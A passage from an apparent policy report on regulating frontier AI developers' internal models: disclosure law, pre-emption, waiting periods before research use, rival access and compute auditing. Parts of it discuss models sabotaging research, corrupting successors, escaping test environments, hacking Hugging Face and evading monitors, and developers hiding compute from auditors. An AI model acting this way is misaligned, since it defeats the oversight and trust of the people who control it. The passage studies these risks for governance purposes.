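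The result depended on the confidentiality rules in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so Monsanto could seek compensation for data from those years. After 1978, the company knew that the agency might disclose its data and submitted it anyway, in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. An AI regulator should therefore state its disclosure rules before it receives the first report, and shouldn't later allow wider disclosure of data it already holds.

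A developer doesn't need the state's permission to keep a model in-house, which weakens the argument that disclosure is a fair exchange for permission. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made each cigarette brand's ingredients public. The court didn't accept that permission to sell cigarettes was enough in return. A state that published developers' training methods would be in a similar position, though publishing only scores would reveal much less.

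xAI also claimed that AB 2013 took its property. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that details about datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found xAI's complaint too general. The law firm Jones Walker points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty. It takes more seriously the point that the law covers systems built before it passed, whose developers had no warning that they would have to disclose anything.

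The public can also ask an agency for a company's filings. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this covers information a company customarily keeps private, at least if the company gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Federal officials who improperly reveal trade secrets can go to prison for up to a year. New York's records law protects trade secrets if their release would substantially harm a company's competitive position, and SB 53 exempts internal-use summaries outright. Monthly scores would need a specific exemption like the one in SB 53, because each request could be disputed under a general one.

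Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. They must request only data that is strictly necessary, secure it properly and delete it once they no longer need it. The duty to delete data could make it harder for a supervisor to compare a developer's answers over several years. Unlike SB 53, the article also provides for sharing confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable agreements.

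### Whether agencies can keep the information safe

A confidentiality clause doesn't protect information from hackers. In April 2025, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency disclosed that intruders had read its officials' emails, which included highly sensitive information about the condition of banks. The intruders had access for well over a year. In response, JPMorgan Chase and another large bank reportedly cut back on the data they sent the agency electronically.

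Stolen filings can be worth money even if they contain no technology. In 2016, hackers entered the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and read companies' earnings reports before publication, and traders made more than $4 million from them. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, someone who saw a jump in its internal scores a month early might profit in the same way. Agencies can also expose filings by accident. In the donor case, the charities found nearly 2,000 confidential filings that California had posted on a public website.

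The risk of losing data rises with the number of agencies that hold it. If five agencies each keep a full copy of a developer's reports, and each has an independent 5% chance of losing its copy in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

The best protection is for a regulator to hold very little of a developer's information. It could store only the scores and read everything else on the developer's own computers. A rival who obtained the scores could learn how fast the developer is improving, but not how. The regulator should never need a copy of the weights. Ball and Frazier similarly think the federal cybersecurity agency must treat information about models as carefully as it treats reports of software flaws, or developers will stop cooperating.

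### Attorney-client privilege

A company can refuse to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) extended this privilege to lawyers' conversations with ordinary employees, but held that it doesn't protect the underlying facts. The privilege would cover a lawyer's memo on whether a new model triggers a duty under SB 53, but not the model's test scores.

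A developer might try to withhold test results by having its lawyers commission the tests. Courts have been generous in protecting internal investigations run by a company's lawyers, but in 2020 a judge ordered Capital One to give people suing it a security firm's report on the theft of customer data by hackers. The judge reasoned that the bank would have commissioned a very similar report for business reasons anyway. Frontier developers test their models throughout training in order to build them, so it would be hard to believe that the scores exist mainly for legal purposes. An investigation into why a model escaped its test environment would be easier to withhold.

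Banking law offers a partial solution. A US federal statute lets banks give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the right to withhold them from everyone else. No equivalent statute covers AI developers, so a company that wanted to be candid with a regulator might worry that its disclosures would help someone who later sued it. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that a company's messages with its in-house lawyers aren't privileged in competition investigations. The AI Office might argue that the same rule applies to its own inquiries.

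### Federal pre-emption of state laws

Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can make federal law that overrides conflicting state law. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute overriding state laws on frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the Trump administration's attempts to override those laws without one.

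An executive order of December 2025 required the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law. It is clearly right that the executive order cannot do so.

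Pressure can still weaken a state law without legal authority behind it. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled. A state considering requiring monthly scores would have to expect a lawsuit and perhaps the loss of federal money.

Congress may settle whether states can require developers to report monthly test scores. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. A monthly reporting requirement would almost certainly count as such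 an obligation. But in November Trahan called for a "floor", under which states could keep laws that protect the public more than federal law does. Democrats take control of the House in January, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill is being rewritten along these lines. Someone would then have to decide whether a state's monthly scores protect the public more than, say, a federal annual audit.

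Existing law already prevents a state from making a developer hand over classified results from a federal test. If CAISI measured a model's hacking ability in a classified setting, the state might have to rely on the developer's own weaker test.

### Developers in other countries

A California warrant doesn't allow state officials to search an office in Beijing or Texas. A US court can order a foreign company that does business in the United States to produce documents, even if the company's own country forbids it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 1987 case about a French aircraft maker. But a company with no American assets can ignore the order. Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval, so a Chinese developer could face penalties at home for complying.

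The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. A developer outside the EU must usually appoint a representative there, who must give the AI Office documents on request. The Commission can fine a San Francisco developer that refuses, but it can't send inspectors into the developer's offices without American consent.

Regulators have the least leverage over foreign developers when it comes to internal models. A foreign developer that sells nothing in a state or in the EU has little to lose by ignoring regulators there, however capable its unreleased models are. Officials would have to learn about those models from the developer's own government or from intelligence agencies.

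### Redrafting the demand

A legislature could avoid many of these challenges by changing how it words the demand.

| Issue | Risky version | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A general power to protect public safety | A statute that names test scores and visits |
| Content of reports | A public rating of each model's danger | Confidential results of named tests |
| Refusal | An automatic fine | A chance to object in court first |
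| The visit | Officials decide when to come and what to search | A neutral schedule and a warrant |
| Documents | Everything on the premises | Scores, logs and the list of models, without legal advice |
| Storage | Full copies at the agency | Scores at the agency, with everything else read on site |

If the law covered only tests that a developer had already chosen to run, the developer could run fewer of them. The state could instead require certain tests as a safety measure, just as it can require a factory to check its boilers. Such a requirement would regulate what the developer does, which is usually easier to defend than regulating what it says.

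Officials would also get earlier warning from the scores than from the visit. At least one monthly report would have been due during the 42 days that Claude Mythos Preview spent in-house, while a visit on one random day of the year would have had about a 12% chance of falling in that period. The visit would be more useful for checking whether the developer had left any models out of its reports.

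## Proposals to limit the gap by law

Regulators would have less to find out if developers released their best models sooner, or had to wait before using a new model for research. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would require one or the other by law. Others would make developers share their internal models, or all of their research, with competitors.

### Amodei's waiting period

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for a federal AI law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes a waiting period before anyone can use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially.

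Amodei wants to prevent what he calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which a model builds its successor, the successor builds another, and no human takes part or understands the results. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. He isn't trying to keep AI out of research altogether, and developers have for years given models routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. With a waiting period, models could still help build better models, but each round would take at least two or three months.

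If Anthropic progresses at the pace METR estimates, a model 60 to 90 days old is about five to seven points behind the newest one on the company's capability index. The wait might narrow the gap between internal and public models, even though the rule wouldn't require anyone to release a model, because a company that can't yet use its new model for research has more reason to start selling access to it.

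Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, worth about one index point. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls the wait an experiment that may get longer. He recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone, and The Straits Times interprets the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

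The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much such waits would slow things down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

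Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain. They also assume the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he considers generous. Anthropic has separately put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

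A California bill introduced in December contains a similar rule. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), it would cover developers that have trained a large model and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months. For a set period after a model's weights last changed, such a developer couldn't use it to automate frontier research, but could still train it, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security work. Lifland and his colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

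### Making release a condition of research use

Brinton proposes a simpler rule, under which developers could use only publicly released models for their own research. He wants the public to be able to see an intelligence explosion if one happens, and he thinks the current gap worsens the race between companies. He argues that the rule would leave most of developers' revenue intact and let the United States keep its lead over China, but he doesn't think it would slow progress enough on its own.

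The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel supports Amodei's waiting period but would add the condition that developers could use a model to build its successor only after the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. They could take as long as they liked to prepare safeguards before release, and could keep a model private forever if they didn't use it to build a successor.

The rules would have had very different effects on Claude Mythos Preview. The table treats February 24, when Anthropic's staff got the model, as the end of training, and counts Fable 5 as the public version of Mythos Preview.

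| Rule | First day that staff could have used the model for research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | March 10 |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | April 25 to May 25 |
| Brinton's rule | June 9 |
| Patel's rule | September 7 |

Fable 5 went offline within days of its release, so under Patel's rule the date might have been even later. Lawmakers would have to decide whether time off the market counts toward the period the rule sets. If it doesn't, a government that suspended a public model would also delay its developer's research.

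Patel expects the gap to grow without a law, because releasing models is becoming riskier and less useful for developers. If each release puts more people out of work, companies may keep their models in-house to avoid a public backlash. Customers may also matter less to them. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from Situational Awareness, an investment firm. According to the letter's estimates, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude, which leaves less than 30% for customers.

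### "Too dangerous for the public, too dangerous for research"

Some insiders think the best internal models are already too dangerous to release. Patel replies that such models would be even more dangerous as AI researchers. His argument has four steps:

1. To release a model safely, a developer needs to trust its behavior, and needs monitors that can catch it helping someone build a weapon.
2. A developer has to solve all of these problems anyway, and others too, before it can trust the model to build its successor.
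3. Failure would be worse in research. An untrustworthy model could corrupt its successor's training data or leave holes in the sealed environments meant to contain it, and the successor would be more capable.
4. A model that isn't safe enough to release is therefore not safe enough to use for research.

The third step is convincing, but the second is doubtful. Suppose a model does exactly what its users ask, has no aims of its own and reports honestly on its work, but anyone can get around its refusals in ten minutes. If one person in a million would ask it for help with a mass killing, 100 million customers would include about 100 such people, while a research staff of 2,000 would have about a 0.2% chance of including even one. Releasing this model could be disastrous, but the developer's researchers could depend on it without first making its refusals harder to get around.

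Patel argues that monitors that miss a user making a bioweapon would also miss a group of rogue agents in the company's data center. That may be true if the monitors are bad at reading a model's reasoning. But a user can split a weapons project into questions that each look like homework, which leaves a monitor little to detect. By contrast, a monitor watching research agents can check what they did to the company's code and data. Missing the user is therefore some evidence that a monitor would miss the agents, but it is far from conclusive.

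The obedient model could still do harm in research. It would obey an executive who wanted the next model to be secretly loyal to him, and it might help build a less obedient successor. Both dangers would remain even if the model's defenses against public misuse were perfect, so they are reasons to be careful with any model in AI research. They don't show that a model unfit for the public is unfit for research.

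Conversely, a model that refuses every dangerous request from customers but covertly sabotages AI research could spend 90 days on the market without causing trouble. AdamYedidia found most of Patel's essay persuasive but doubted that a public period without incident would be strong evidence that a model was safe to use for research.

Anthropic's current policy shows why a developer's reason for withholding a model matters. Constantin reports that the company has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, but lets staff use a new model to develop better ones after 14 days. If weak classifiers are the only problem, this may be reasonable, since they aren't meant to stop the company's own researchers. If the company is also struggling to control the models, as insiders told Axios in November, Patel's argument applies fully. A law could require developers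 to tell a regulator why they are withholding each model, and to provide evidence if they say misuse is the only reason.

### Misuse, copying and theft

Patel's rule would put developers under pressure to release models too early. Every week spent improving safeguards would delay the company's research by a week, so managers would want to hear that the safeguards were ready. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have had to choose between delaying its own research and putting a powerful hacking tool on general sale. Amodei's rule would create less of this pressure, because the wait would end whether or not the company released the model.

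Release also makes a model easier to copy, because competitors can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Under Patel's rule, they would have 90 days to do this before the developer's own staff could use the model to build its successor. Patel suggests that public models could refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use them to speed up their own research. But distillation can work with answers on other subjects. The refusals would also keep outsiders from measuring the ability that worries regulators most, so government testers would need a version without them.

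Many American objections to slowing down concern China. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slower American progress would slow Chinese companies too, since they would have weaker models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. This is a better argument for a waiting period than for early release, which would give those companies newer models to copy.

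*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States' main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more research, a country can use extra computing power to run more AI researchers and experiments, so the United States could slow down and still keep its advantage. Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power and the United States couldn't. Lifland is less optimistic about relying on the American lead, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the lead would last. He therefore wants an agreement with China.

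Theft is a problem for every version of the waiting period. Selling access to a model doesn't hand over its weights, but a model that staff can't yet use for research is just as valuable to a thief, who has no reason to observe the wait. If someone stole the weights on the first day of a 90-day wait, the thief could use the model for research nearly three months before its developer could. Developers would therefore need strong security from the day they finished training.

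### Giving rivals the same models

Another proposal would require a developer to let researchers at rival companies use a model, without giving them the model's weights, once the developer's own staff began using it. This would remove much of the competitive reason to build a secret research model.

Suppose Anthropic could spend $2 billion on making Claude better at AI research, and expected the resulting lead over Google DeepMind to be worth $3 billion. If DeepMind's researchers got the model on the same day as Anthropic's, Anthropic would lose that lead and might spend the money on something else. Each company would have reason to let another pay for research tools that all of them could use. Companies would then invest less in automating AI research, without a regulator having to decide which models were dangerous. Rivals' safety teams could also look for problems in the models, and might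 have spotted some in the OpenAI research models that hacked Hugging Face.

Developers would still have a strong reason to build models that are good at coding, because customers pay for them. In the short term, the rule would probably also speed up the companies that are behind. A developer might try to get around the rule by serving rivals a weaker version or charging a price that nobody would pay.

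A more serious objection follows from Patel's third step. If building a successor is the most dangerous thing a model can do, this rule would let several companies do it at the same time with the same new model. A scheming model could then influence the next generation at every major developer. Requiring all of them to wait would reduce this danger but make the plan less simple.

### Total research transparency

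*Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an arms-control agreement between the United States and China, goes furthest. Under "total research transparency", anyone could see almost anything that an AI researcher could see, such as training code or the design of a model, and could run the same experiments as a developer's researchers. Model weights and customer data would stay protected, and not even the researchers could see the weights directly. If one country disliked something in the other's research, the two could discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

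Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains the attraction by describing how hard it was to gather information for METR's Frontier Risk Report. METR had to show that each question it asked companies was obviously connected to the risk of misaligned AI. It couldn't simply ask them to describe their training in detail, so it had little chance of finding problems it hadn't already thought of. Companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss everything the companies had shared.

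If research were open, outside scientists wouldn't need to know in advance which facts would matter. Competitors' researchers, who know the subject best and have good reason to object to cheating, could point out violations as they happened. A company would also find it much harder to train secret loyalties into a model that a government or army relied on.

Total transparency is the only one of these proposals that would reveal a new training method before anyone had used it to train a model. Its main drawback is this same disclosure, which Cotra acknowledges would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead over China. Cotra expects governments to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors. Published methods can also help other developers go faster, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's November assessment. The plan relies on the agreement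 to stop developers from using the methods to go faster, and would be dangerous if a capable developer stayed outside the agreement.

### Renamed and split models

A rule that applies to each new model gives developers a reason to split their progress into updates too small to count as new models. Suppose lawmakers decide that a model is "significantly" more capable if it scores at least three index points above the one before it. At METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, the company could introduce a monthly update about 2.5 points better than the last. Its models would improve by nearly 30 points in a year without the company ever having to wait.

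To deal with this, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each version with the last model to complete its wait. The second monthly update would then be about five points ahead and would have to wait. Once one version crossed the threshold, the rule would cover the whole family of models, so a developer couldn't avoid it by renaming a version.

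The wait would start when the developer sent an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. It might last ten days at first and later rise to 90. Until it ended, staff could keep training that version but could otherwise use it only for safety testing. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, such as when the developer needed a corrected model to stop a harmful one. annawang chose not to block further training as well, because that would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

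Even this rule depends on measuring capability well. Anthropic's Model 2 might have escaped it if judged by the company's index, despite being much better at research than Mythos 5. California's SB 27 avoids this problem by starting the waiting period whenever the weights change. Under the bill, a company that wanted to keep improving a model while staff used it for research, as Anthropic may have done with Mythos Preview, would have to set aside a fixed copy for the waiting period.

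Developers could also label product development as safety work. SB 27 allows safety and security work during the wait, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either safety research or product development. Officials would need to check what researchers were doing as well as which model they were using.

### What officials would still have to check

Under each rule, officials would have to judge what the company is doing, which is simpler than judging how dangerous a model is. But they would need information from inside the company to do so.

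| Rule | What someone would have to verify |
|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | No model still in its waiting period is doing research |
| Brinton's and Patel's rules | Every model doing research has a public version that is just as capable |
| Access for rivals | Rivals get every model that staff use, at full strength |
| Total research transparency | No research happens outside the shared systems |

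Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all such rules need companies to account for how they use their computing power and outside auditors to check those accounts. Otherwise, a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. He argues that this applies even to rules that don't mention computing power, such as a delay to internal use.

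*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system in which companies would log everything their chips do, including who ran each job and which model it used. Dean and Larsen accept that the basic version wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures.

That may be good enough for their main proposal, which is to limit the share of computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable. In their example, pacing reduces this share from 66% to 20%. If the true figure were 26%, most of the reduction would remain. But if a developer with a million chips hid 6% of its computing power, it would have 60,000 chips on which to run a model still in its waiting period. Under the more cautious of the earlier assumptions about Anthropic's Fermat project, those chips could do all of the project's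 computation in about an hour and a half. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider limits on computing power about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

Employees could help where the accounts fall short. If a law required developers to wait 60 days before using a model internally, an engineer who noticed the model writing training code after three weeks would have a clear violation to report.
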